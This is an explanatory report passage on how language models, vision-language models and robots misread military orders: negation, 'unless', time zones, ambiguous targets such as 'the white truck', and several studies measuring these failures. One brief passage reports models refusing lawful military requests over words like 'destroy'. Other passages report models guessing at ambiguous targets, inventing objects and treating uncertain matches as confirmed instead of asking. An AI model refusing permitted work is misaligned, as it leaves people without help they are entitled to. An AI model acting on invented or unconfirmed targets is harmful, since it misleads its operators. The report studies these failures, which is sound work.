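Outsiders have few ways to check scores on military knowledge tests. EdgeRunner AI withholds its questions for national security reasons, although members of the US military and civil servants can ask to audit them. No independent check of its results appears to be public. FitzGerald and colleagues mention two other test sets, MilBench and JointStaffBench. JointStaffBench covers publications shared by all the US services, and people outside the military cannot see its full contents.

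Military vocabulary can also make a model refuse a lawful order. General-purpose models are trained to refuse requests that sound harmful, and words such as "destroy" are routine in military planning. FitzGerald and colleagues were preparing to test how often models deflect such requests, but gave no results.

### Orders between allies

In coalition operations, a translation that is correct in everyday language can be wrong on the radio. The agreed French equivalent of "say again" is "répétez". Software that translated a French operator's "répétez" word for word would produce "repeat", which an English-speaking gunner could take as an order to fire again. The French equivalent of "wilco" is "aperçu", which ordinarily means "noticed" or "glimpsed", so a literal translation would lose the promise to comply. A translator, human or machine, has to recognise these words as radio procedure before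 translating them.

Other pairs of words look alike but differ in meaning. The French verb "contrôler" often means to check or inspect, while "control" in an English order may require a force to dominate an area. Drones sent to check a bridge might leave after one pass, whereas controlling it would require them to stay. Even a good translation may not convey the doctrine behind a word, because two armies can use matching terms for tasks with different distances, timings or permission to fire.

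Language models also tend to be less accurate in languages with little training text, and public military writing in those languages is even scarcer. The EdgeRunner tests take their questions from US military sources, so a high score does not show that a model would understand a Polish or Korean order, or an English order from someone trained in another country's doctrine. Unfamiliar accents add to the problem when the order is spoken, as in the tests by Wee and colleagues.

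Allies who share a language can still misunderstand each other. The best-known example comes from the Battle of the Imjin River in April 1951, during the Korean War. Brigadier Tom Brodie commanded a British brigade that, according to the National Army Museum, faced three Chinese divisions. Chinese forces surrounded one of his battalions, the Glosters, on a hill. War History Online's *The Miscommunication That Doomed the ‘Glorious Glosters’* tells the popular version, in which Brodie told his American superior, Major General Robert Soule, that things were "a bit sticky". In this account, Soule did not recognise the phrase as British understatement for a desperate situation, concluded that the battalion was holding, and sent no extra support.

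The evidence for this story is thin. *More on That Sticky Situation at the Imjin River* (2016), a post on a personal blog, accepts that Brodie made the remark but points out that the sources appear to be British. One is Anthony Farrar-Hockley, the battalion's adjutant, and another is an interview Brodie gave the historian Max Hastings much later. Soule died in 1952 and left no account of what he understood.

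The US Army's official history gives other reasons for Soule's confidence. According to the copy in Korean War Online's *On the Western Front*, Brodie assured Soule on 24 April that the Glosters could hold out until a relief force reached them the next day. Later that day Brodie asked to withdraw them after dark, but Soule refused because he expected heavy losses. That evening, Brodie's headquarters described the position as "fairly safe". According to another report, the Glosters had asked for some artillery but were "OK". The battalion had started the battle with about 700 men, of whom about 350 were still fit to fight, and its commander had warned Brodie that it could not hold much longer.

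The official history also contradicts the claim that Soule offered no more help. He had planned a relief attack with two infantry battalions but cancelled it on the morning of 25 April, when his superior ordered a general withdrawal. A platoon of light tanks then tried and failed to reach the hill. Chinese forces captured 530 of the Glosters.

Brodie may well have said "sticky", but the word alone can't explain the loss of the battalion. Several reports without any British slang also falsely reassured Soule, and the commander's accurate warning seems to have weakened as it was relayed from the hill to him. Better knowledge of idiom would have fixed only part of the problem. A report that half the battalion was out of action would have been much harder to misread.

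Software that passes messages between allies could repeat this failure. A model may correctly interpret "a bit sticky" as "difficult" but get the degree of difficulty wrong, because that depends on the speaker and on what is normal in the speaker's army. If it condenses the message into a status such as "minor difficulty", the recipient no longer sees the phrase that might have prompted a question. Translation software can reduce this risk by showing the original words beside its version and by prompting the sender for figures, such as ammunition left or troops fit to fight.

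### Battle management languages

Military engineers have tried to avoid these problems by fixing meanings in advance. A battle management language is a standard, restricted language for orders and reports that people and computers are meant to interpret in only one way. Freestone explains that it is especially useful between coalition partners with different languages and military cultures, and that armed forces now also need it to communicate with and between machines.

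In a typical design, an order is a structured record whose fields accept only terms from an agreed list. "Screen" would have one published definition, so its everyday meanings would not matter. A French headquarters and an American drone could display the term under different names without changing the task.

A commander can express only what the language's designers expected. For example, "Follow the white truck" requires an identifier for the truck, and none is available to enter before launch. The designers could add a free-text field, but that would bring back the ambiguity of ordinary language. "Unless the convoy has left" requires a way to express exceptions and an agreed signal that the convoy has gone. If the language has neither, the commander must leave the exception out or send another order later. Adding terms and fields makes the language more expressive, but also harder to learn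 and harder for every ally to install.

Learning the terms may be easier than giving complete instructions. Freestone points to attempts, starting in the 1960s, to let people program computers in everyday English, which failed mainly because of ambiguity and missing context. Beginners struggled less with programming vocabulary than with spelling out every step and saying what would count as success. A commander under fire would have to do the same. Freestone concludes that no existing language works well both between people and between people and machines.

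Language models can convert a freely worded order into the restricted language, which seems to offer a way around this. Freestone warns that the conversion may lose the commander's intent, and advises the Australian Army not to use such systems for tasks that require high levels of trust or autonomous decisions. The paper bases this warning on the nature of language and doesn't measure how often the conversion fails.

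The restricted format makes some omissions easier to detect. If every "screen" task must name the unit to protect, the software can detect that the sample order leaves that field empty, then stop and prompt the commander to fill it. This check fails if the model fills the field with a plausible guess.

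## Negation, conditions and times in orders

The last sentence of the sample order is "Do not cross the river before 0600 unless the convoy has left." The software can identify the river, the convoy and the action from the nouns and verb, but "not", "before" and "unless" determine when the drones may cross. If it attaches one of these words to the wrong part of the sentence, it can identify the right river and convoy and still send the drones across at the wrong time.

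### What the last sentence permits

"Not" applies only to crossing the river before 0600, not to screening the bridge or following the truck, which are in the previous sentence. The sentence also does not order anyone to cross at 0600. A soldier would normally assume that the drones may cross from then on, but software that treats every time in an order as a time to act might send them across at exactly 0600.

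"Unless" is harder to pin down. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2023), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, analysed the word so that they could convert rules for robots into logic. Their example is a care robot that should open the curtains on request, unless the person is undressed. Following the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, they define it this way:

A unless B = if not B, then A

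Under this definition, the sample order means "if the convoy has not left, do not cross before 0600". The definition does not specify what happens once the convoy has gone. Most listeners would conclude that the ban then ends, but Troquard and colleagues would class that as an implicature, a conclusion listeners draw that is not part of the sentence's meaning. A speaker can withdraw an implicature without contradiction, as a commander could here by adding "and if it has left, check with me first".

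The sentence therefore has at least three readings. On the strict reading, it bans early crossings while the convoy is in place and has no other effect. On the permissive reading, the drones may cross once the convoy leaves or 0600 arrives. On the trigger reading, the convoy's departure is a signal to cross.

| Time | Convoy | Strict reading | Permissive reading | Trigger reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
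| 0530 | Still there | Must not cross | Must not cross | Must not cross |
| 0530 | Gone | No answer | May cross | Must cross |
| 0610 | Still there | No answer | May cross | May cross |
| 0610 | Gone | No answer | May cross | Must cross |

The permissive reading is the most natural. The trigger reading could send drones over the river for no reason, and the strict reading could leave them waiting for permission that the commander thinks they already have. Troquard and colleagues define "A unless B, in which case C" as two rules, "if not B, then A" and "if B, then C", so writing "unless the convoy has left, in which case you may cross" would rule out both the strict and the trigger reading.

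Suppose the white truck crosses the river at 0530. If the convoy has gone, the permissive reading lets the drones follow the truck across, and "follow the white truck" gives them a reason to. If the convoy is still there, the ban conflicts with the order to follow. The ban should normally take priority, because it limits how the drones carry out their other tasks, and they can keep a camera on the truck from the near bank. But the grammar does not rank the two instructions, so the designers have to build that ranking into the software.

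"Only if" and "until" cause related problems. "Cross only if the convoy has left" forbids crossing while the convoy is there but does not order a crossing afterwards. Without "only", the same words become a command to go. Engineers often write such rules in linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators for "always", "eventually" and "until", and *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) describes software that translates robot instructions into it. In the standard version of this logic, "A until B" is true only if B eventually happens. A rule of "no crossing until the convoy has left" would then count as broken if the convoy never left, even if no drone ever crossed. The sample order fits a different formula better:

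always: if a drone is crossing, then the time is 0600 or later, or the convoy has left

This formula forbids the same crossings under the strict and permissive readings. The readings differ in whether the software treats everything the formula does not forbid as allowed.

Specialists also make mistakes with "unless". *Widely Interpretable Semantic Representation* (2023), which sets out a scheme for annotating sentence meaning, points out that the guidelines of an established scheme wrongly turn "We will win the tournament unless we lose the final game" into "we will not win if we lose" instead of "we will win if we do not lose". Only the second version implies a win if the final ends in a draw. The same error in the sample order could produce "cross before 0600 if the convoy has left", which is the trigger reading.

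### Knowing the time and whether the convoy has left

A drone that crosses at 0530 with the convoy still in place may have broken the ban for several reasons. The software may have misinterpreted the rule. It may have interpreted the rule correctly but wrongly determined that the convoy had gone or that 0600 had passed. Or it may have had both the rule and the facts right but failed to apply the rule in flight, for example because the route planner computed the shortest path without checking for bans. Each fault needs a different repair. To tell them apart, an investigator needs a log of the stored rule, the drone's clock reading and its information about the convoy at the moment of crossing.

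The order does not specify a time zone. Armed forces often use Coordinated Universal Time (Zulu time). Where local time is five hours behind Zulu, 0600 Zulu is 0100 local time, so a drone using Zulu would treat the ban as over five hours earlier than a commander who meant local time intended. Where local time is eight hours ahead, the drone would wait until 1400 local time. Adding a zone letter, as in "0600Z", makes the time zone clear. The date can also be unclear. If the commander gives the order at 0610, the time limit has either already passed or refers to the next morning.

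The order does not name anyone to confirm that the convoy has left. The drones could look for it, the convoy's commander could report by radio, or the operator could decide. A camera view of an empty road is weak evidence, since the convoy may be under trees or may not have arrived yet. "Has left" could also mean that the first vehicle has moved off or that the last one has cleared the area.

When nobody knows where the convoy is, the drone's behaviour can depend on how a programmer writes the rule. Troquard and colleagues separate facts that a robot senses from duties that follow from them, and show how to run such rules in Prolog, a programming language based on logic. In Prolog, "not" before a statement succeeds whenever the program cannot prove that statement. If the programmer bans early crossings whenever the program cannot prove that the convoy has left, a drone without information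 stays where it is. But if the ban applies only when the program can prove that the convoy is present, the same drone is allowed to cross.

### Tests of "not" in text and pictures

Recent language models still make mistakes with "not" in short questions. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) negated questions that a model had answered correctly, turning "What is the capital of Spain?" into "What is not the capital of Spain?", for which any other city would be correct. They then counted how often the model changed its answer. GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 48.0% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 60.3%. In the rest, they repeated the original answer, which was now wrong. Six open models changed their answers in 28.9% to 62.6% of cases.

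These figures probably overstate the risk for military orders. Hardly anyone asks what is not the capital of Spain, so a model may have treated the "not" as a typing mistake, whereas an order not to cross a river is normal. The researchers checked samples of the questions and the grading by hand, but this does not show how often people would get the same questions wrong. It is still worrying that the models repeated an answer more often when they had been confident in it, because models may then be least likely to obey a ban when the forbidden action is the obvious one, such as following a truck across a bridge.

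Researchers disagree about the cause. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, found that open models contain components that process negation correctly, but that attention in the later layers overrides them with a shortcut. Accuracy improved greatly when they disabled those attention components. Yoon and colleagues found that a negation reduces the model's support for the original answer and increases its support for a favourite alternative, but that this shift can be too small. In one component of Gemma 3-12B, attention to the words behind the original answer fell from 36.3% to 8.6% when the model succeeded, but only from 38.1% to 17.2% when it failed. In both accounts, the model registers the "not" internally but can still give the wrong answer.

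Mentioning the forbidden thing can even make it more likely. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied instructions not to use a particular word and found that the instruction raised that word's probability in 27% of failures and 13% of successes. The form of the negation also matters. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports very different accuracy when the same negation is written as a prefix and as the word "not", so a developer who has tested "crossing is not authorised" should also test "crossing is unauthorised".

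Negation also affects searches of a camera image, for example when an operator asks for the truck with no trailer. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) introduces NegBench, a set of 79,000 examples built mainly to test CLIP-type models, which score how well a caption matches a picture. In one task, a model had to pick the right description of a picture from four that differed in what they affirmed or denied. The best of five CLIP models scored 39%, compared with 25% for guessing. On one collection of photographs, OpenAI's CLIP was right on 82% of questions when the correct answer affirmed that something was present but only 3% when it denied this, and a model seven times larger did no better.

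Models that write their answers also have trouble with negation. *NegVQA* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 vision-language models on 7,379 two-choice questions about images and found large drops in scores when the questions contained a negation. As models grew, their scores first fell and then rose. Pictures may no longer be the main difficulty for newer general models. In the tests by Yoon and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 changed its answer in 73.7% and 68.6% of cases on the two picture sets, against an average of about 55% on the four text sets. But a drone that relies on an older CLIP-type matcher to find its target will still have the matcher's weakness, however good the language model that reads the order is.

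### Robots told what to avoid

The drop is far larger in a test with robots. In *Tell Robot What Not to Do*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements. For the same scene, they paired an ordinary instruction with a negated one, such as to put any food except the chips on a plate. A trial succeeded only if the robot finished the task and respected the exclusion.

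The model π0.5, trained only on ordinary instructions, succeeded on 92.77% of ordinary instructions in simulation and 2.60% of negated ones. On five household tasks with a real robot arm, the rates were 91.6% and 12.4%. In the cooking task, the arm succeeded in 49 of 50 ordinary trials and none of the 50 negated ones. A robot choosing at random would probably have respected the exclusion some of the time, so the arm may have favoured the excluded option because the instruction mentioned it.

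The vision-language models in these robots had learned from large amounts of text and images, but that knowledge did not carry over to the robots' movements. APT, a training method designed to preserve it, reached only 8.20% success on negated instructions. Li and colleagues then looked for the point where the meaning was lost. Stopping the movement generator from reading the instruction directly barely changed its actions, but cutting the link between the instruction and the image left the robot unable to tell a permitted action from an excluded one. The instruction guided the arm mainly by changing what the model picked out in the image. Correcting only the model's internal version of the instruction gave 21.35% success on negated instructions, and correcting its effect on the image as well raised this to 88.45%.

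The result applies most directly to designs in which one model turns the order directly into movement. A drone system with a separate planning stage can store the river as a line on a map and the ban as a rule about that line. Ordinary software can then check each route against that rule. The language model still has to produce the right rule, but the camera and flight controls don't have to process the negation.

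### Tests of conditions, dates and deadlines

To follow a conditional rule, a model must determine whether the condition holds and then choose the matching action. *Test, then Route* (2026) examined rules of the form "if P, then A, otherwise B" and found that language models handle these steps separately. The first step worked in much the same way across prompt languages and kinds of condition. The second was tied to particular words, and the paper warns that an adjustment made for "refuse" will not work for "decline". A drone model ordered to cross if the convoy has left, and otherwise to hold, could correctly determine that the convoy has not left and still choose to cross. A fix that works for "hold" might also fail for "wait".

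Small models are weak at time calculations. *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026) tests cases such as the night when clocks go forward, the international date line, and Kathmandu's offset of five hours and 45 minutes. On 500 realistic questions that a language model wrote and people checked, GPT-5-nano got 73.2% right, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite 57.8%, and four open models between 10.2% and 28.0%. Answers had to match the correct ones exactly. Larger models might do much better, but small ones are easier to run on a drone without a network. A unit can avoid many of the hard cases by giving all times in Zulu, which has no summer time.

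Multiple-choice scores can overstate how well a model handles times, since a drone interpreting "0600" in an order has no list of options to choose from. The same study ran its models on TRAM, an older collection of tests on the order of events and other aspects of time. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite scored 95.2% on multiple-choice questions and 67.0% when it had to write a short answer, while GPT-5-nano scored 89.4% and 43.6%. Strict rules about the form of the short answers may explain part of the drop.

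Ordinary code can easily do the calculation. In *SPAN* (2025), which covers conversions between calendars, a system whose language model wrote a program for the calculation averaged 95.31%. The remaining risk is that the model gives the program the wrong time zone or date.

Keeping to a deadline also requires knowing the current time, and a language model has no clock of its own. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) tested pairs of models negotiating the terms of a job. The models closed nearly every deal when the limit was a number of turns. When the limit was in real time, they often did substantially better if they received repeated updates on the time left than if they received the deadline only once.

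Showing a model the time may not be enough, though. *AgentTime* (2026) notes that agents (language models that use software tools to carry out tasks) keep failing even when they have timestamps. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) describes agents that decide whether to use a tool without properly accounting for elapsed time. In the sample mission, such an agent might rely at 0530 on a convoy report from 0430 when it should request a new one. A simple timer could mark old reports as expired and keep the ban in force until 0600 without involving the language model.

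### Longer reasoning, positive wording and explicit rules

Letting a model reason before it answers seems to help with negation. In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) asked 16 models whether they agreed with proposals such as "They should do this" and "They should not do this" in 14 moral dilemmas. A consistent model would agree with the first wording as often as it disagreed with the second. Four small open models agreed with the first in 24% of answers but disagreed with the second in 77%. A reasoning version of Grok-4.1 was 57% less sensitive to the wording than the version without reasoning, but even the best reasoning models had trouble with more complex negated sentences. Elkins and Chun caution that they tested moral opinions, not obedience to operational instructions, and that forcing models to agree or disagree exaggerated the effect.

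Training a model to reason can also make it worse at following instructions. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025) compared models before and after such training on IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions that a program can check, such as leaving out certain words. A version of Llama-3.3-70B fell from 90.38% to 78.74%, and one of Qwen2.5-32B fell from 80.96% to 58.04%. The comparison covers open models from 2025 and measures the effect of particular training methods, not of giving one model more time to think. A buyer would have to test the exact model with reasoning on and off.

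Another option is to rewrite a ban as a positive instruction. "Stay on this side of the river until 0600 or until the convoy has left, whichever comes first" tells the drones where to be without using "not". Li and colleagues tested having a small vision-language model rewrite each instruction for the robot. Success on negated instructions rose from 2.60% to 55.70%, but success on ordinary ones fell from 92.77% to 71.58% because the rewriter sometimes spoiled clear instructions. Among the negated instructions, rewriting gave 94% success when the instruction excluded a property, but only 25.5% when it involved a comparison between objects. A larger rewriter might do better, and a commander who phrases the order positively doesn't need one.

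Retraining worked better on the same tasks. Training π0.5 on demonstrations of negated instructions took about 180 hours and raised its success on those instructions to 88.60%. Li and colleagues' method needed no new demonstrations, took 4.6 hours and reached 88.45%, with almost no loss on ordinary instructions. On the real arm, it raised success on negated instructions from 12.4% to 88.8%. The arm still failed about one time in nine, even though the researchers had specifically prepared the model for these exclusions.

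Listing the rules in the prompt has mixed effects. *When 1+1 ≠ 2* tested prompts that restated the conventions for time and the required answer format. On realistic questions, Phi-4, an open model, improved from 28.0% to 45.0%, while GPT-5-nano stayed at about 73%. On a larger set of computer-generated questions, Phi-4 gave answers in a valid format far more often, but its accuracy fell from 40.8% to 35.8%. A well-formatted list of constraints is therefore poor evidence that the model has understood them.

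An explicit rule is more useful when separate software enforces it. *ConformalNL2LTL* lets the user set a minimum success rate for translating instructions into temporal logic, and a program can then check each planned movement against the resulting formula. This check would catch a route planner that had dropped the ban. The success rate applies only to the translation, and only on tasks like those used to calibrate it. It does not cover a false report that the convoy has left. If the translation is wrong, the program will enforce the wrong rule, so the operator needs to see what the rule permits at 0530 and 0610, with the convoy present and with it gone.

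## Which object is meant: unclear descriptions and wrong guesses

The white truck in the sample order isn't on any map, unlike the river, so the drones have to identify it by camera in flight. The order describes the truck only by colour and type, so a language model can interpret the sentence correctly and still send the drones after the wrong vehicle.

### From a phrase to a patch of pixels

Many systems start with a detector, a program that finds the regions of a picture that might match a phrase. It converts the phrase and each region into lists of numbers, compares them to give each region a score, and draws a box around every region that scores above a threshold. Other systems use only a vision-language model, which writes out the coordinates of the box.

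The system then has to choose a box and follow the object inside it. *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to do this in video. The model picks the frame in which the target is easiest to see and marks the target with a box and a point. A second program then traces the object through the rest of the footage, so a wrong choice in that one frame affects the whole video.

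Suppose the camera shows two white trucks, which score 0.71 and 0.69 for how well their pixels fit the words "white truck". A system that takes the highest score will follow the first, which may have scored higher because it is closer or less muddy. The scores do not show which truck the commander meant, so if both are in fact white trucks, even a wide gap between the scores would not help.

If the detector's threshold is low, it may select a pale van as the best match when no white truck is in view. A higher threshold makes this error less likely, but the detector may then miss a real white truck that is partly covered by dust or trees.

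Colour is also unreliable. Low sun can make a silver truck look white, and street lamps can make a white one look orange. Before dawn, a drone may have to use a thermal camera, which shows heat instead of colour. Many thermal displays show hot objects as white, so a "white truck" on the screen may just have a warm engine. For *RefDrone*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected descriptions of objects in drone photographs and had a language model double-check the colours, because lighting and partly hidden objects can cause errors.

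### Missing, ambiguous and underspecified referents

A referent is missing if nothing in the scene fits the description, and ambiguous if several things do. It is underspecified if the words give too little information to identify any object or place, as in "follow that one" when no gesture or earlier message shows which one is meant.

These problems need different responses. When the truck is missing, a drone can search, wait or report that it found nothing. When there are two white trucks, it can show the operator both and prompt for a choice. For "follow that one", the software may be unable to determine even what kind of object to show, so the operator has to give a fuller order.

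Poor light causes a separate problem, because the description may fit exactly one truck while the software can't tell which. Flying closer or waiting for daylight could solve this. But if the description fits two white trucks, a better view won't show which one the commander meant, unless the order or the mission gives a further clue.

Current models may be more likely to miss a second white truck in the scene than an unclear phrase in the order. *Seeing Isn't Resolving* (2026) tested vision-language systems, including Qwen3-VL, on Japanese conversations about pictures. The systems reliably recognised ambiguity in the language but not ambiguity that came from the scene.

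A system also needs to keep a list of every object that still fits the description. If the operator adds "the one with the trailer", the list should shrink, perhaps to one truck. Inadumi, Lee and Yoshino (2026) tested this skill in *Recognizing Dialogue Ambiguity via Candidate Set Visual Grounding* and found that models with stronger visual grounding were not necessarily better at it. A supplier's accuracy figure for finding clearly described objects is therefore a poor guide to whether the system will notice a second truck.

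### How often models guess

*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) measures how often models abstain when they should. A model abstains when it asks, refuses or reports doubt instead of acting on an instruction that cannot be safely resolved. The paper's test, RoboAbstention, pairs 1,250 images from five robotics collections with 6,069 instructions, none of which a robot should simply carry out. The images mainly show indoor scenes with objects that a robot arm could handle.

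Claude Sonnet 4.6 listed the objects in each test image with their colour, size and condition. Ordinary code then searched the lists for problems, such as two red bowls, and filled in one of 171 sentence templates to produce a test instruction like "pick up the red bowl". Besides the three kinds of referent problem, the test covers personal preferences ("my favorite drink"), physically impossible actions, requests that need senses the robot lacks, contradictions and false assumptions.

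Six models received the images and instructions and described what they would do as the robot. Another model, GPT-5.4 Mini, classified each answer as acting or abstaining. Its labels matched human labels on 97.5% of a sample of 200 answers.

| Model | All instructions | Missing referent | Ambiguous referent | Underspecified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.0% | 75.2% | 6.0% | 20.5% |
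| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.4% | 59.4% | 2.4% | 23.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 18.8% | 47.7% | 3.8% | 4.0% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 Preview | 16.5% | 31.7% | 1.9% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.9% | 10.4% | 0.0% | 19.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 9.2% | 23.2% | 1.4% | 1.8% |

The table shows how often each model abstained, so higher figures are better. On average, the models abstained on 41.3% of instructions with missing referents and 2.6% of those with ambiguous ones. GPT-5.4 did not abstain on any of the 420 ambiguous instructions. Gemini Robotics ER, which Google built for robots, did worse than the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Flash. Size made little difference among three versions of GPT-5.4.

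Some of these guesses would be harmless in a kitchen, where someone who asks for a red bowl may be happy with either of two. Guessing matters much more when the objects are trucks and only one belongs to the enemy.

The models would probably be less careful in the field than the result for missing objects suggests. Yeke and colleagues chose missing objects that would be surprising in the scene, such as a rubber duck. A drone is more likely to encounter an object that almost fits the description, such as a silver truck where the commander expected a white one.

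To find out why GPT-5.4 acted when it should have abstained, the researchers had a language model sort GPT-5.4's failures into groups. In the largest group, with 964 cases, GPT-5.4 picked one plausible target. In 702 cases it treated an uncertain match as confirmed, and in 430 it invented an object, such as a red card that was not in the picture. In 90 cases it substituted a similar-looking object, such as a toy apple for a real one. The groups overlap in meaning, so the counts are only a rough guide.

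In another 287 cases, GPT-5.4 planned to search for a missing object and then continue as if the search would succeed. Such plans should be interpreted differently for drones, because searching is part of the job when the truck is not in view at launch. The danger arises if the drone finds no white truck and selects something similar instead. A useful military test would therefore let the system search and then check whether it reported failure.

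### More reasoning and better prompts

Longer reasoning seemed to help with negation, but it did not make models more cautious here. GPT-5.4 Mini abstained on 14.2% of the instructions with no extra reasoning, 14.8% with a low amount, 11.6% with a medium amount and 9.8% with a high amount. For missing referents, its abstention rate fell from 12.7% to 4.6%. Yeke and colleagues suggest that extra reasoning may help a model construct a plausible plan when it should recognise that no valid one exists. For ambiguous referents, abstentions rose from two to seven out of 420, still under 2%.

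Changing the prompt had a far greater effect. The original prompt told the model to be "concise and action-oriented" and did not mention that it could decline or ask. The researchers tried adding a list of situations in which to abstain, adding worked examples, and adding both. They tested two models on 1,000 of the instructions:

| Prompt | Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 Preview | GPT-5.4 Mini |
|---|---|---|
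| Original | 18.2% | 15.4% |
| With rules for abstaining | 90.8% | 88.3% |
| With examples | 90.5% | 76.0% |
| With both | 93.6% | 88.6% |

The low scores in the main test therefore partly reflect what the models were told about their job, and a drone developer could easily write a better prompt. But the gains from the new prompts are probably larger than a developer would see in practice, because those prompts described the same eight kinds of problem that the test contained. The models might still miss a kind that the prompt doesn't describe. Even with both additions, GPT-5.4 Mini acted on about one in nine instructions that it should have questioned.

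The test also cannot detect excessive caution. Every instruction calls for abstention, so a robot that refused everything would score 100%. A drone that asked "which truck?" when only one was in view would soon annoy its operator, who might then start answering its questions without reading them.

The templates and still images limit the results further. Templates make the test easy to check, but their language is tidier and more repetitive than people's. Each model saw one image and one instruction, with no earlier conversation that might explain "that one" and no chance to look again. If Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed an object or got its colour wrong, the test could also label a clear instruction ambiguous. Newer models may behave differently, but there appears to be no public retest of them.

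### From guesses to wrong choices

A model that guesses on 97.4% of ambiguous instructions does not choose the wrong object 97.4% of the time. RoboAbstention has no record of which bowl the speaker wanted, so it cannot measure wrong choices. They depend on how often the model guesses and how often its guesses are wrong:

share of ambiguous orders that lead to the wrong object = share guessed × share of guesses that are wrong

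With two equally likely candidates, a random guess is wrong half the time, so the wrong-object rate for ambiguous orders is 0.974 × 0.5, or about 49%. The rate rises to about 65% with three candidates and about 78% with five. These figures are illustrations, not measurements. If the model used clues such as the truck's direction of travel to guess right 80% of the time, the rate would fall to about 19%. Choosing the nearest truck by default could do worse than chance if commanders often meant distant ones.

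The error rate across all orders also depends on how many are ambiguous. If one order in twenty is ambiguous between two objects, a 49% error rate on those orders means errors on about 2.4% of all orders. Public sources give no figure for how often military orders are ambiguous in this way.

The video test by Yang and colleagues comes closer to measuring wrong choices because it specifies which object the user wanted. It has 1,500 clips, each with an ambiguous description, such as one that fits several parked vehicles, and a system must outline the intended object. The score, out of 100, combines how well the outline covers that object with how accurately it follows the edges.

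The table compares two systems' scores with the score expected from choosing an object at random, assuming that every outline is perfect and a wrong object scores zero. UniPixel-7B had the best overall score among the systems that do not ask questions. IC-Seg-8B, which Yang and colleagues built, can ask the user for more detail.

| Objects that fit the description | Random choice, perfect outlines | UniPixel-7B | IC-Seg-8B |
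|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 50 | 42.4 | 63.7 |
| Three to five | 20 to 33 | 27.7 | 57.4 |
| Six or more | At most 17 | 20.3 | 45.5 |

UniPixel's scores are close to those for random choice, which is consistent with guessing but doesn't prove it. A poor outline of the right object also loses points, and a system can gain some by outlining several objects at once, so we can't calculate from the scores exactly how often it chose the wrong object.

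Asking questions improved the scores considerably, but they remained far below 100. Some of the remaining loss must come from outlining and some from poor use of the answers. In one example, the user wanted a white car, but a partly trained version of the system asked about an orange bicycle and kept returning to it after the user said it was wrong.

### Recognising that an instruction is unclear

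A test of whether a system asks for clarification at the right times needs clear instructions as well as unclear ones. Ding, Tang and colleagues (2026) built such a test in *3D Instruction Ambiguity Detection*. It has 22,081 instructions about 703 indoor scenes, and 52.5% of the instructions are ambiguous. Three people labelled each instruction, and the researchers kept only those on which all three agreed. This makes the labels reliable but removes the borderline cases that would be hardest for a machine.

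Nearly half of the ambiguous instructions named a type of object when the scene contained several of that type. Others used a vague quality ("the large chair"), a direction that depends on the viewpoint ("to the left of"), or a verb with several meanings ("deal with the cup"). Viewpoint is a particular problem for a group of drones, because the truck on the left for one drone will be on the right for another on the opposite side of the road. Using a compass direction, as in "the northern truck", avoids this problem.

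Without special training, the models made opposite mistakes:

| Model | Several matching objects, correctly flagged | Clear instructions, correctly accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 3.1% | 98.4% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3-VL | 27.5% | 78.2% | 56.8% |
| LLaVA-Video | 90.4% | 20.5% | 57.9% |
| LLaVA-3D | 59.6% | 54.3% | 64.2% |
| AmbiVer | 53.6% | 67.7% | 66.2% |

LLaVA-NeXT-Video treated almost every instruction as clear, much like the models in RoboAbstention. LLaVA-Video rejected about four in five clear instructions, but would score very well on a test with only unclear ones. A system that called every instruction ambiguous would score 52.5% overall, so even the best result, from the researchers' own AmbiVer, is modest.

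Training on similar examples helped a great deal. Ten existing models scored between 76.9% and 82.8% on a separate set of scenes after this training, and AmbiVer scored 84.8% on the same scenes. About one judgement in six was still wrong, even though the rooms were of the same kind as those in the training data.

AmbiVer finds possible targets in many video frames and works out which sightings are of the same object. It then gives a vision-language model a close-up of each candidate and an overhead map of the room, which the model uses to judge whether the instruction is ambiguous. Accuracy fell from 66.2% to 58.6% when the researchers removed the step that merges sightings, because the system then counted one object seen from two angles as two. Drones that share video could make the same mistake and ask which truck to follow when there is only one.

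When the researchers removed all the pictures and left only the text, accuracy fell to 54.0%, close to chance.

### Unclear directions and failed journeys

In the tests above, models produce only a description, an outline or a judgement. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *What Limits Vision-and-Language Navigation?*, studied a simulated robot following written directions through a building. They selected 100 journeys in which a system called StreamVLN reached its goal and 100 in which it failed. Three other models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, then examined the instructions and ten images from each correct route.

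On average, they judged that the route or direction was unclear in 48.3% of the failed journeys and 22.7% of the successful ones. Unclear stopping places were also 17.7 percentage points more common in the failed journeys. StreamVLN reached its goal in 57.0% of all journeys under normal conditions. If the sample is typical, it failed on about 62% of the instructions with an unclear route or direction and 34% of the others.

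Wang and colleagues conclude that ambiguity directly increases the chance of failure, but the comparison shows only that ambiguity and failure occur together. Long routes through complicated buildings may be hard both to describe and to follow. The labels also came from language models, and the other tests show that these models judge ambiguity poorly. A stronger experiment would have the same robot travel the same route twice, once with the unclear directions and once with a corrected version.

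### From kitchens to the view from a drone

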